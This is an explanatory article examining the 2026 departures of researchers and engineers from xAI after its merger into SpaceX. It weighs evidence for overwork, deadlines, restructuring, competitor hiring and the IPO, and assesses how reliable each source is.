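# Why researchers and engineers left SpaceXAI in 2026: work culture, deadlines, restructuring and the IPO

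## What happened at xAI and SpaceXAI in 2026

xAI was an artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in 2023. It made Grok, a family of AI models and the chatbot that runs on them. In February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought xAI, and in May Musk gave the business a new name, SpaceXAI. Many of the people who built Grok left during those months. The Information, a subscription news site that covers the technology industry, reported on 14 May that more than 50 researchers and engineers had gone since SpaceX took over. Press accounts offered several reasons, among them overwork, unrealistic deadlines, the reorganisation after the merger, and SpaceX's coming IPO (initial public offering, the first sale of a company's shares on a stock exchange).

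### From the acquisition to the listing

SpaceX announced its purchase of xAI on Monday 2 February, in a statement signed by Musk. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). Musk controlled both companies, so xAI's staff still answered to him. It was their second merger in under a year. xAI had acquired X, the social network formerly called Twitter, on 28 March 2025, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of the paperwork a company files with the US regulator before it sells shares to the public.

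xAI's founders began leaving well before the merger with SpaceX. Musk started the company with eleven other people (accounts that mention twelve founders usually include Musk). Four of the eleven had left by the end of January 2026, before the merger, so it did not cause their departures. Nolan (2026), in the Fortune article *X-odus*, names the four: Kyle Kosic, who went to OpenAI in mid-2024; Christian Szegedy, who left in February 2025; Igor Babuschkin, who left that August to start a venture capital firm; and Greg Yang, who left in January 2026 for health reasons.

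Departures then sped up. Tony Wu, who led the reasoning team, announced on 9 February that he was leaving, and Jimmy Ba, who led research and safety, followed a day later. From employees' public posts, Nolan also found at least six other researchers who had left in the previous few weeks, though some may have left before the deal. The reasons were unclear at the time. Musk was reportedly already planning to take the combined company public as early as June, so anyone who left after this point could have read in the press that an IPO was probably a few months away.

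On 11 February, Musk told staff that xAI would now work in four groups: Grok's chatbot and voice product, coding, the Imagine video product, and Macrohard, a project to build a software company run by AI agents (Bloomberg, *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart*, 2026).

A second round of exits came in March. Zihang Dai, another co-founder, left in the second week of the month. On 12 March Guodong Zhang, the co-founder who ran Imagine, announced his departure, and Musk promised on X to rebuild the company from the foundations. Haotian Liu, who had worked closely with Zhang, also left, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026). The next day the Financial Times reported new job cuts and an audit of xAI by managers from SpaceX and Tesla, according to Reuters' summary of the article, *Musk ousts more xAI founders as AI coding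 effort falters, FT reports* (Babu, 2026). By 16 March nine of the eleven co-founders had left, and Fortune (2026) reported that about a dozen senior engineers had left earlier. The last two co-founders were gone by the end of the month.

In April Michael Nicolls, an executive from SpaceX's Starlink satellite business, became xAI's president. On 6 May Musk wrote on X that xAI would dissolve as a separate company and "it will just be SpaceXAI", as Bernama's *Musk Says XAI To No Longer Operate As Separate Company* (2026) reported. The same day the company announced that it would give Anthropic, a rival AI developer, access to Colossus 1, one of its supercomputers. The Information published its count on 14 May. SpaceX listed on 12 June and raised $75 billion, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026).

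xAI later ceased to exist as a legal entity. dev.ua's *Elon Musk liquidated xAI and created SpaceXAI* described this as completing the plan from May. The business has called itself SpaceX Super Intelligence since October.

### What the count covers

The Information's count covers only people who worked on the Grok models, so it presumably excludes most of X's staff. They left through "layoffs, firings and voluntary departures" in the little over three months after SpaceX acquired the lab, at a rate of about one person every two days. The count is in addition to the co-founders, all of whom except Musk have left. The numbers come from several unnamed people with knowledge of the moves.

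Later accounts have been less precise about this. *SpaceX Faces Talent Drain As 50+ xAI Staff Reportedly Exit For Meta* (Ashraf, 2026), published on the investor site Stocktwits, opens with more than 50 people leaving "to join other tech firms". Its next paragraph includes layoffs and firings among the departures, and the hires it then lists total about 20. It is unclear where the other 30 or so went, or whether they had jobs to go to.

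The earlier tallies can't be added to this one. Nolan's six researchers and Fortune's dozen engineers probably overlap with each other and with the 50, and some of them may have left too early to be included in that count. The three figures (a handful in February, a dozen or more by mid-March, over 50 by mid-May) don't show that most people left in the spring, because Nolan was counting people who had posted about leaving and Fortune was counting senior engineers. Both groups are smaller than the one The Information asked about, so the early numbers are minimums.

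The share of xAI's researchers who left is not known outside the company, because the count of 50 departures covers both researchers and engineers. Ashraf's summary of The Information's report says xAI had about 200 researchers in late 2025. If all 50 people who left were researchers, the lab lost about one in four of them, but if half were engineers, it lost about one in eight.

The dates also don't match. The 200 is from late 2025, but the count of departures starts in February, so it misses anyone who left in January. It also doesn't subtract new hires. In March, for example, xAI hired Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg from the coding startup Cursor, and its recruiters went back to candidates the company had once turned down. Ashraf writes that the departures brought the 200 down but doesn't say how many researchers remained.

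The leaders of the coding, Grok voice and world models teams left in early May, according to Ashraf. World models are AI systems that learn to predict how a scene or environment will change. The pre-training team also lost people, including its lead, Juntang Zhuang. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of building an AI model, in which the model learns from a vast body of data, and all the later stages build on the result. Zhuang had led pre-training for Grok 2 mini, an earlier Grok model, and also lists work on OpenAI's GPT-4 on a personal web page.

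A breakdown of the 50 by type of exit would help most, but the published summary of The Information's account doesn't include one, and none seems to have appeared elsewhere in the months since. SpaceX's filings also seem to contain very little on the subject. On 16 June SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds and owns no SpaceX stock, complained to the US securities regulator that SpaceX had left out even the co-founders' exits. The closest disclosure in Bloomberg's account of the filing is a general line about continuing "changes in personnel" and "organizational restructurings" in the AI business.

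### Layoffs, firings and resignations

In a layoff, the employer dismisses people because it is cutting a job or a team, in principle regardless of the quality of their work. The clearest example at Musk's AI business came in November 2026, when the company laid off around 60 people who had worked on Grok Imagine, most of the team, in about a week, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. One management decision can produce about as many exits as the whole May count.

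A person is fired when the employer ends their job because of how it judges their work or conduct. In the March audit, for example, the managers from SpaceX and Tesla fired several employees after finding their work inadequate, according to Babu.

The Information uses "voluntary departure" to mean a resignation. Ba and Wu are the obvious cases. Both confirmed their resignations on social media and expressed gratitude for their time at xAI. *Leadership Shakeup Deepens at xAI as Two Co Founders Exit*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, interpreted their posts as indicating a move to new opportunities.

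Some exits don't fit neatly into any of these categories. Zhang announced his own departure, so it was formally a resignation. But according to the Financial Times's sources, he had taken the blame for problems with the coding product, and Musk had already relieved him of his main duties. A better term is "pressured resignation", where the employee resigns but knows or can see that the employer wants them gone. As a co-founder, Zhang is not included in the count of 50. If the count includes others who left this way, they could be classed as "firings" or "voluntary departures", depending on who described their exits to The Information.

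It's a mistake to look for a single reason 50 people left, because employees have their own reasons for resigning and the company has its own for laying people off or firing them. If 10 of the 50 resigned and the company removed the other 40, long hours could directly account for at most 10 exits. If 40 resigned and the company removed 10, the cuts directly account for only 10, and we would still need to know why the other 40 wanted to go. The Information's sentence fits both cases equally well.

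The word "directly" matters in that example because one cause can lead to another. Exhausted people may do worse work and lose their jobs for it. People who see a round of cuts may start answering recruiters' messages. Someone who resigns may also have several reasons and mention only one.

### The competing explanations

The explanations below are compatible with one another, and some of them apply only to people who chose to go.

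- Musk's demands on people's time and energy burned them out.
- Managers set deadlines for new models and products that the staff thought nobody could meet.
- The company itself removed people, or broke up the teams they belonged to, as it reorganised after the merger.
- The approaching IPO promised to turn employees' shares into money, and people with money can afford to quit.
- The IPO also gave SpaceX a reason to want quick results from its AI business, and the pressure to produce them fell on the staff.
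- Competitors such as Meta, the owner of Facebook, and the AI startup Thinking Machines Lab made better offers.
- Researchers came to doubt that Grok could catch up with the leading models, and wanted to work somewhere with a better chance.

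## Who gave each reason, and how far it can be trusted

Very few of the people who left have publicly explained why, and the company has said little about individual cases. The evidence for the explanations above comes from statements by people who left and by the company, anonymous sources, court filings, and reporters' inferences.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A public statement by someone who left is good evidence for simple facts, such as the date and whether the person calls the exit a resignation. It's weaker evidence of motives, even though people know their own motives best, because the old boss, the next employer and possible investors will all read it. Each statement also covers only one person, so Greg Yang's health explains only his own exit.

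Most of the criticism of xAI comes from anonymous sources, who can be franker than named ones, but readers can't tell who is speaking. "A former employee" could be someone the company fired in March or someone who left for a better job at Meta. There may also be very few of these sources. Much of the criticism published in February came from two former employees who spoke to The Verge, a technology news site. According to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, one of them said that many people at the company had grown disillusioned with Grok's sexual content and lack of safety standards, but this is one person's impression of how colleagues felt.

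Headlines can distort such accounts further. Tangermann's *Former xAI Staffers Say They Were Burned Out by the Company's Carelessness* quotes the same two people complaining about safety and about copying competitors, but none of the quotations mentions long hours or exhaustion. Someone who saw only the headline could mistake the article for support for the overwork explanation.

After Ba and Wu left, Musk wrote on X that xAI had reorganised to work faster and that this "unfortunately required parting ways with some people". The company knows whom it dismissed, so this is good evidence that it removed somebody in February, but Musk didn't say who. He also had a reason to present departures as the company's decision, since resignations would reflect worse on him. Fortune reported his more general argument that some people suit a company's early stage better than its later ones, which could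 be true of almost anyone who leaves a startup.

Musk's statements are also incomplete. When he announced in March that he was rebuilding xAI, he compared the process to an earlier one at Tesla. Tangermann points out in *Elon Musk Orders Sweeping Layoffs as xAI Fails to Catch Up* that he didn't mention the job cuts that the Financial Times reported the next day. The company's representatives didn't immediately respond when Nolan asked about the February exits.

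Court filings are more specific than any of these, because lawyers have to set out dates and events that the other side can dispute. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) describes one in which the engineer Devin Kim alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025 over his safety warnings. Kim now heads a think tank on AI safety, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). That could mean he cared about safety all along, but it also gives him a stake in how people see the dispute. His exit came too early to be among the 50.

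In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, alleging that he had taken trade secrets to bring to OpenAI. Bloomberg's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports that xAI's lawyers said Li quit three days after selling about $7 million of shares. Even if that is true, the timing doesn't show whether he would have stayed without the money.

A court filing presents one side's case until a court rules on it. The law affects which reasons appear in filings. An engineer who says the company fired him for reporting a danger may have a claim, but a well-paid engineer who quit over long hours usually doesn't. Court records will therefore contain plenty about safety complaints and stolen secrets and very little about exhaustion, even if exhaustion is far more common.

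The remaining reasons are inferences that reporters drew from the circumstances. When Ba and Wu left, Theo Wayt, who covers Musk for The Information, wrote that people usually leave when Musk focuses on a problem, because he either fires them or makes them "so miserable they quit". Wayt thought this seemed to have happened again. He had some evidence, having reported the week before that Musk was unhappy with Grok's progress. He also expected other senior people to leave soon, and they did. But the later exits fit his explanation whether Musk fired people or they quit because they had had enough.

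The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026) makes the more modest claim that the exits "are not ordinary startup attrition". This seems right, given that every co-founder except Musk left within two years, but it doesn't show which of the other explanations is correct.

### How the May explanations spread

Wayt also wrote the 14 May story that reported more than 50 exits. His sources attributed them to overwork and unrealistic deadlines. Ashraf's summary says only that a culture of extreme overwork "likely contributed", which is a much weaker claim than that 50 people quit because they were exhausted.

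The Information described its sources as people with knowledge of the moves. Such people would know who had left and probably where they went, but they might know much less about why. A manager or recruiter could correctly list 50 people who left and still be guessing at most of their motives.

Rebecca Bellan covered the story for TechCrunch, another technology news site, on the same day. She repeated the points about overwork and deadlines and added her own conjecture that some employees may have left because they could now cash out their shares. The Decoder had reported in February that several people who left were using money from the SpaceX merger to start companies, including an AI infrastructure startup called Nuraline. This gives her conjecture some support, but it doesn't show that they would have stayed without the money.

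Most later articles rewrote Wayt's story, Bellan's, or both, so ten articles that give the overwork explanation probably rely on the same group of sources. An article counts as confirmation only if it has sources of its own.

The best candidate for independent support predates the May story. According to The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk's Tech-Bro Grudge Is Driving His Company Into Turmoil*, insiders had told the Financial Times that senior people were leaving Tesla and xAI over punishing hours, sudden changes of direction and Musk's politics. The overwork explanation is more believable because a different newspaper heard it earlier. But these insiders were describing earlier exits at two companies, and some of them may also have spoken to Wayt. Musk's politics were prominent in the Financial Times account but aren't among the main reasons in the May coverage. They may have mattered less by then,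 or nobody may have brought them up.

The deadlines explanation has weaker support in earlier reporting. In February, Nolan mentioned reported tensions inside xAI over technical demands and the pace of product development. That is close to a complaint about deadlines, but she didn't present it as the reason anyone had left.

Ashraf's summary also changed the emphasis of Wayt's reporting. On 15 May, Wayt discussed the exits on The Information's daily video programme, along with what its producers called Musk's "DOGE-style" restructuring of the company. DOGE was the cost-cutting drive that Musk led in the US government in 2025. Ashraf's summary mentions layoffs and firings, but the only reasons it gives are overwork and competitors' pay, which don't explain why the company would dismiss someone.

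The table shows where the main explanations came from.

| Reason | Who first gave it | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Overwork | Insiders speaking to the Financial Times about earlier exits; The Information's sources for the 50 | Anonymous sources |
| Unrealistic deadlines | The Information's sources, in May | Anonymous sources |
| Reorganisation and dismissals | Musk, in February | Employer's statement |
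| Cashing out shares | Bellan, in May | Reporter's inference |
| Competitors' offers | The Information, in May | Reported hires and pay offers; the motive is an inference |
| Doubts about Grok | Two former employees speaking to The Verge, in February | Anonymous sources |

Musk is the only person in the table who gave a reason under his own name and was in a position to know, but he is also the one blamed in most of the other explanations.

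### Where the word "toxic" came from

*Mass Exodus at SpaceXAI*, an article with no byline, quotes an unnamed former senior engineer: "The merger created a toxic environment where burnout became the norm." The article also appears, with the same opening and quotation, on a site with a casino-themed name and on a third site. The third site's version, Whatschat's *Mass Exodus at SpaceXAI* (2026), is timestamped 15 May, the day after the stories by Wayt and Bellan.

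All three pages credit TechCrunch, but Bellan's article doesn't contain the engineer's remark or the quotations around it. The pages also date the merger to January instead of February, and describe it as joining Musk's AI division to SpaceX's "internal AI team". They warn of delays to Starlink and to autonomous landing systems, although the 50 people in The Information's count worked on Grok. They also mention internal memos "seen by this outlet", even though the same text appears on several unrelated sites.

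Most likely, someone used software to rewrite Bellan's article, and the software made up the quotations. The rewritten version gives the same reasons, including burnout, recruiting by competitors and employees cashing out, but attributes them to people who seem to have first-hand knowledge. One of them, a supposed former manager named John Torres, says that Musk demands 100-hour weeks. Neither that figure nor the word "toxic" should count as testimony about xAI.

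No established outlet appears to have called SpaceXAI toxic based on its own reporting about these exits. Searches for "toxic" lead back to this text and its copies.

People may still have been unhappy there. Tangermann reported that one of The Verge's sources said "you survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants", and many people would call such a workplace toxic. But even a genuine quotation using that word wouldn't do much to explain why people left. "Toxic" could refer to the hours, fear of the boss or constant reorganisation, which are separate explanations supported by different evidence.

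### The farewell posts

Ba, Wu, Zhang and Liu all said friendly goodbyes in public. Nolan reported that Ba thanked Musk and promised to "continue to stay close as a friend of the team". Ba also wrote that it was "time to recalibrate", according to The Default State, a newsletter. That was the closest he came to giving a reason, and it would fit exhaustion, a new idea or a quarrel with Musk about equally well. Wu was also grateful, and didn't make his plans clear.

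Zhang and Liu posted similar farewells when they left in March, and also gave almost no reasons. Such posts can leave out a lot; Zhang, for example, gave no hint in his that Musk had reportedly already taken away his main duties.

Commentators have drawn opposite conclusions from the same posts. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East took Ba's and Wu's as a sign that they were moving on to new opportunities. The Default State argued that senior people who don't explain an exit either can't say what they want to or are choosing not to, and that both signal "discomfort". But someone who is content and considers the reason private might also choose not to explain, so silence alone doesn't show discomfort.

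Ba's silence about his reasons suggests he was unhappy only if unhappy people stay silent more often than contented ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone starts out thinking Ba was equally likely to have left unhappy or content. If 90% of unhappy leavers and 80% of contented ones give no reason, his silence should raise the estimate that he was unhappy from 50% to about 53%. If 80% of unhappy leavers and 95% of contented ones write something friendly, the warmth of his post alone should lower the estimate from 50% to about 46%. Both changes are small because most people at this level write a polite, vague goodbye however they feel.

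People who leave have good reasons not to say publicly why they left. AI research is a small field, and a public attack on a former boss could put off the next employer or investor. Someone planning a startup may not want competitors to know about it yet. Some leavers may also have signed non-disparagement terms, promising not to criticise the company, often in return for severance pay. There is no public evidence on whether any of these four did.

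SpaceX paid for xAI with its own stock, so people who left with vested shares (shares earned by staying long enough) presumably held SpaceX stock. They couldn't sell it on a stock exchange until the IPO in June. SpaceX employees had usually sold their shares through tender offers, which were sales the company organised about twice a year. HR Grapevine (2024) reported that SpaceX could exclude people from these sales if it decided they had committed "an act of dishonesty against the company" or broken its written policies. This also applied to former employees, according to HR Katha's *SpaceX employees can't sell stock without approval* (2024), and SpaceX could buy back vested shares within six months of someone leaving for any reason.

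For someone who left in early February, the six months would have run until August. These were SpaceX's terms in 2024, and it's unclear whether they applied to shares that came from xAI or whether the buyback right continued after the IPO. But even a small chance of losing access to millions of dollars in SpaceX stock is reason enough to be polite about the company on X.

Research on exit interviews suggests that this kind of caution is common in ordinary jobs too. *A Study of Exit Interviews* (Zarandona and Camuso, 1985) compared the reasons employees gave when they left with the reasons they gave 18 months later. The share who named pay and benefits fell from 38% to 12%. The share who named their supervisor rose from 4% to 24%, presumably because people no longer needed the supervisor's goodwill.

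The later answers aren't necessarily the true ones. People forget, and someone who is happy in a new job may remember the old one as worse than it was. The study is also four decades old, and its participants weren't famous researchers writing for a public audience. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that people who didn't complain about Musk in their farewell posts had no complaints about him. It would also be wrong to assume that every friendly post hides a grievance, since even after 18 months about three quarters of the people in the study blamed something other than their supervisor.

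The people who spoke anonymously to The Verge and The Information were in some ways more like the employees at 18 months, because they could criticise Musk without being named. But Zarandona and Camuso went back to people whether or not they had a complaint, while reporters hear from those willing to talk, and people with a grievance are probably more willing than most.

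## Work culture and deadlines

Some critics of xAI said the hours were too long, some said Musk and his managers treated people badly, and at least one said deadlines left too little time to train a model properly. A company can have any one of these problems without the other two, and the evidence for each at xAI comes from different people at different times, although headlines often group them together as "burnout" or "toxic culture".

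### Hours, treatment and deadlines

Working long hours means regularly working far more than a normal full-time week of about 40 hours. Abusive treatment concerns how people behave, mainly how bosses treat their staff. A deadline is unrealistic if the team couldn't finish the work to the intended standard by then, even if everyone worked as hard as they could.

xAI's early history includes a case of long hours without either of the other problems. Toby Pohlen, a co-founder who left in February 2026, described it the following month in a post on X, which Business Insider covered in *xAI founding member describes 'grind' to get first Grok model out* (2026). At 1:30 a.m. on 3 November 2023, Musk texted the company's group chat that the team would need to go "extremely hardcore" for 36 hours. At that point xAI had a partly fine-tuned model and a half-finished interface. By the following evening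 it had announced Grok to the world. Pohlen remembers the sprint fondly, and the team met the deadline, so the deadline was evidently realistic.

Abuse and impossible deadlines can both occur without long hours. A manager can belittle people all day and still send them home at five. If a training run needs ten weeks on the company's chips and the boss wants the model in six, working longer hours won't speed up the chips. The staff could work ordinary hours and either miss the deadline or meet it by leaving something out.

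### How long people worked

The most specific evidence about hours is from 2025, and some of it comes from named former executives. Mike Liberatore, xAI's chief financial officer, left after 102 days and went to OpenAI. He wrote on LinkedIn that he loved working hard and had worked seven days a week in the office and "120+ hours per week", according to The Irish Times' *Elon Musk hit by exodus of senior staff over burnout and politics* (2025). That is about 17 hours a day. Robert Keele, the general counsel, left after 16 months and wrote that he didn't see his two toddlers enough, illustrating the point with an AI-generated video of a lawyer screaming while shovelling molten coal.

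Neither of them built models, and both left before the merger with SpaceX. Their accounts show what xAI demanded of its executives in 2025. The demands on engineers were probably not much lighter, but these accounts can't show why anyone left in 2026.

The Irish Times reprinted a Financial Times report, apparently the one that The Daily Beast summarised. The reporters spoke to more than a dozen current and former employees of Musk's companies, and one of his advisers described "a 24/7 campaign-style work ethos". They found that more people were quitting from burnout or disillusionment, but also that many had left happily after long service, to start companies or take a break.

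Among the researchers, Greg Yang came closest to blaming his workload in public. He thought he had probably caught Lyme disease long before, but noticed symptoms only after he pushed himself "hard building xAI" and, he believed, weakened his immune system, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Co-Founder Yang Leaves Musk’s Startup After Lyme Diagnosis* (2026). He too left before the merger, but he stayed on as an informal adviser, so he doesn't seem to have resented the company for his illness.

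The evidence from 2026 is vaguer. In March, The Next Web's *Elon Musk is tearing xAI down to build it back up. Again* reported that insiders attributed the departures to burnout and Musk's management style, and that morale was poor. eWeek's *Elon Musk Rebuilding xAI Amid High Employee Turnover, Founder Departures* attributed a year of high turnover to very heavy workloads, mandatory office work, and rivals' offers. Both articles draw on the Financial Times, so they count as one source. In May, The Information reported that some people had left because of extreme overwork. None of these reports gives working hours for the people who built Grok, or how many of the 50 who quit did so because of their hours.

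xAI was also far from the only AI company working like this. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about the software industry, collected examples from other startups. Lovable's job descriptions promised "Long hours, high pace", CodeRabbit's team was still releasing software at 2:30 one morning, and Cognition announced that many of its people "literally live where we work". A researcher who left xAI for another startup couldn't assume the hours would be shorter. That doesn't rule out overwork as a reason for leaving, because people put up with long hours more easily in a job they like, but it does mean that hours alone don't distinguish xAI from places that were hiring its staff.

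### Whether the culture was toxic

The quotations that call SpaceXAI "toxic" came from an unreliable text, but the company's culture could still fit the description, depending on how the word is defined. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why Every Leader Needs to Worry About Toxic Culture* bases its definition on more than 1.3 million Glassdoor reviews that US employees of large companies wrote about their employers. It sorts the negative comments into 128 topics, identifies those associated with the lowest ratings of a company's culture, and groups the worst into five attributes.

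| Attribute | What it covers | Reports about xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Disrespectful | Employees feel that the company doesn't respect them | Hints |
| Noninclusive | Unfair treatment of groups such as women or older workers; cliques and favouritism | Hints of favouritism |
| Unethical | Dishonesty, lack of integrity, breaking regulations | Allegations by former staff |
| Cutthroat | Colleagues sabotage one another | None found |
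| Abusive | Managers show sustained hostility, such as bullying or shouting | Nothing specific |

Long hours and short deadlines aren't among the five attributes, so someone could work 100 hours a week at a company that has none of them.

"Unethical" fits best, if neglecting safety counts. A former employee said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", according to Futurism's *Safety Last*. In 2025 an insider told the Financial Times that "Elon loyalists" were making worrying decisions about safety. That remark and Liberatore's reported clashes with Musk's inner circle hint at favouritism, but neither account claims that loyalists got jobs they didn't deserve. The former employee who spoke of surviving by "shutting up" presumably didn't feel very respected.

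Abuse is harder to establish. The definition requires sustained hostile behaviour, so a boss who takes a bad day out on the team doesn't qualify. Theo Wayt's description of Musk making people miserable until they quit comes close to meeting it, but doesn't specify what Musk did to them. A brutal schedule could make people just as miserable without counting as abuse under this definition.

The reports clearly fit one of the five attributes, but most of the evidence comes from unnamed people. They also can't show how widespread the problem was. At the average large company in the study, 10% of reviewers mentioned at least one toxic element, and the figure ranged from 2% to 22%. Reporters could therefore find a few former employees with such complaints at almost any company with hundreds of staff. Finding out whether xAI was worse than most would require surveying a representative sample of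 the people who worked there.

The same research group had earlier linked culture to attrition, the share of a workforce that leaves in a given period. In *Toxic Culture Is Driving the Great Resignation* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2022), Donald Sull, Charles Sull and Ben Zweig used 34 million online profiles to estimate attrition at 538 companies between April and September 2021. They then used a statistical model to predict the difference between each company's attrition and its industry average from how often, and how favourably, employees' reviews mentioned each of 172 topics.

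Toxic culture contributed 10.4 times as much to the model's predictions as pay did. Job insecurity and reorganisation came next. Pay ranked 16th, and burnout, workload and work-life balance weren't among the main predictors either.

The figure of 10.4 compares how well toxic culture and pay predicted which companies lost more people than their competitors. It doesn't mean that ten people quit over a toxic culture for every one who quit over pay. If every company in an industry pays about the same, pay can't predict the differences between them, even if everyone who leaves cares about money. Sull and his co-authors similarly think remote work had a modest effect because companies in the same industry tend to adopt similar policies. The same may be true of long hours. If most AI startups demand them, a study like this could find no effect of hours on relative attrition even while exhausted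 people were quitting all over the industry.

The study's measure of attrition also includes layoffs and firings, as The Information's count does. According to the study, forced exits made up less than a quarter of the total at large US companies in that period, so most of the departures it measured were voluntary. The proportion of forced exits at xAI could be very different.

Musk's SpaceX and Tesla, along with the chipmaker Nvidia, had the best reviews for innovation, but their attrition was three standard deviations above their industry averages, far outside the usual range. The paper suggests that staying at the forefront takes longer hours, a faster pace and more stress, and that people find such work exciting but hard to sustain. It treats this as indirect evidence that burnout contributes to attrition. The result fits the overwork explanation well, although the data come from an unusual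 year for the US job market and predate xAI by about two years.

### Deadlines and the quality of Grok

The complaint most specific to building AI models is about deadlines. One of The Information's sources said unrealistic training deadlines had led people to cut corners on Grok. Only one person is known to have said this, and the published accounts don't identify the Grok model or the shortcuts taken.

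In February, the Financial Times reported that Jimmy Ba had resigned after tensions in the technical team over demands to improve the performance of xAI's models, as Musk pushed to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Reuters summary in Daily Sabah's *Exodus grows as 2 co-founders of Elon Musk's xAI resign*. Intelligibberish's *Half of xAI's Founding Team Has Left* (2026) quotes the Financial Times as blaming "unrealistic expectations about technical developments". That wording is closer to the complaint in May, but Reuters is the more reliable source because Intelligibberish is careless with facts, dating Igor Babuschkin's exit a year too early.

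The February reports support the claim that Musk wanted more than some of his researchers thought they could deliver. Even if the wording is right, they don't show that he wanted it too soon, because an expectation can also be unrealistic when a team has too few people or nobody knows how to do the work.

In March, Musk said at a conference that Grok was behind in coding and that he aimed to catch up by the middle of the year, three to four months away.

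A fixed release date can make a model worse because some of the work takes a set amount of time, which leaves less time for the rest. This applies to large AI models in general, and nobody has published a schedule showing whether it happened with Grok. A team usually starts by collecting data and removing duplicates, spam and any copies of the questions it will use to test the model. It then trains small trial models to choose good settings. The main training run comes next and can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. Afterwards the team trains the model further on examples of good answers and tests it.

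The main training run takes roughly the amount of computation divided by the speed of the chips, so working late does little to shorten it. Suppose a team has 20 weeks and the run takes ten of them. If managers bring the deadline forward by five weeks, the team loses a quarter of its total time but half of the time it had for everything else.

Each way the team can save those five weeks carries risks. With less data cleaning, the model learns from more junk. If test questions stay in the training data, the model's test scores will be too high, and the team may not notice the damage until customers do. With fewer trial runs, the team is more likely to choose bad settings and find out weeks into the main run. Less testing leaves more faults for users to discover. Training on less data would shorten the main run but usually produces a weaker model. More chips would help if the company has them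 to spare and its software can use them efficiently.

Deadlines can also help. Researchers sometimes spend weeks on trial runs that change nothing, and a deadline makes them stop. The 36-hour sprint in 2023 probably worked because xAI had already trained the underlying model. Most of the remaining work was the kind people can finish sooner by staying up all night.

SpaceX's own account is more reassuring than the anonymous source's. In its *S-1/A*, filed before the IPO, SpaceX wrote that it devotes "significant resources to develop, test, and maintain" its AI, and warned in the same sentence that it may not find every problem in time. Lawyers write such passages to protect the company from lawsuits. The passage doesn't contradict the complaint, since a company can spend a lot on testing overall and still rush a particular model.

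Rushed work might drive researchers away because they care about the quality of what they make, or because they expect to take the blame when it disappoints. Guodong Zhang, who took the blame for the coding product, is a possible example of the second reason, though there is no report that a deadline caused that product's problems.

### The case for speed

Musk defended the pace to staff at the meeting on 11 February. "What matters is velocity and acceleration," he said, according to Bloomberg. "If you are moving faster, you will be the leader."

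Musk's basic argument is sound, because a lab that is behind will eventually overtake its competitors if it keeps improving faster than they do. How long this takes depends on the gap and the difference in speed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Grok was six months behind the best coding models. If xAI improved its models 1.5 times as fast as its competitors, it would gain half a month every month and catch up after a year. To catch up in three and a half months, it would have to improve them about 2.7 times as fast. So someone could agree with Musk about the value of speed and still think his target for coding was unrealistic.

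Pohlen agreed with him about speed. After leaving, he wrote that a "hardcore engineering culture" was one of the best ways to make real progress, and that a small, motivated team could beat much bigger companies. But he thought this worked when the goal and the way to reach it were "crystal clear", and he warned against working late just to be seen and against confusing "pain with progress". He was also looking forward to more than eight hours' sleep. As a co-founder he probably owned a lot of SpaceX stock, so he had some reason to be kind, but his advice is more detailed than the usual polite farewell. He seems to have both admired the culture and found it tiring.

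Some employees praised the pace while they were still there. One engineer described a 19-hour workday and said he had never felt more alive, according to Finviz's *Engineer Describes 19-Hour Workday at Elon Musk's xAI in Viral Post*. On his first day, he was still in the office with his teammates at 9 p.m., and he wrote that he loved the "high energy and intensity". Musk reportedly worked long hours too, sometimes spending up to 18 hours reviewing teams' presentations, according to Storyboard18's *Inside xAI* (2025), which covered another engineer's account of working there.

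Public praise from current employees, like a friendly farewell post, is less reliable because the boss may read it. The engineer with the 19-hour day was also new, and how people feel in their first weeks at a job is a poor predictor of how they'll feel after two years.

But these posts point to a problem with the overwork explanation. xAI was famous for its long hours, and people on X joked about employees sleeping in tents at the office. Most people who hated the idea would have applied elsewhere, so those who joined were probably more tolerant of long hours than the average engineer. A former Tesla executive told the Financial Times that working for Musk is fine for people who share his goal and can "grin and bear it", and that many do. For overwork to explain a wave of resignations, many people who had accepted the hours would have to change their minds. Keele's remark about his children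 suggests that some do.

Musk's argument also leaves out how departures can slow the company down. If the pace drives out researchers who know how the models work, their replacements need time to learn. Musk could answer that the people who left were the slow ones, but it's hard to say how often that's true without knowing who resigned and who was fired.

### Whether the pressure explains the timing

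The overwork and deadline explanations can be combined into one argument:

1. The people who built Grok worked extreme hours, and Musk set deadlines that some of them thought they couldn't meet.
2. These conditions made people want to leave.
3. Many of the 50 resigned for this reason.
4. The pressure grew after the merger, which is why so many left when they did.

The evidence for long hours is good, at least in 2025, but the evidence for the deadlines is thinner. The Information's sources said such conditions made some people want to leave, and several earlier leavers said or implied the same about themselves, so this is very likely true. It is much less certain that many of the 50 resigned for this reason, since it's unclear how many resigned at all.

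The main objection is that xAI demanded extreme hours in 2023 and again in 2025, well before SpaceX bought it. Long hours alone can't explain why people started leaving faster in February 2026.

This is a strong objection to the claim that overwork caused the increase in exits, but a weak one to the claim that overwork caused some of them. If long hours drove out five people every month, both before and after the merger, they would account for about 17 of the 50 exits that The Information counted over three and a third months, or about a third, without contributing to the increase.

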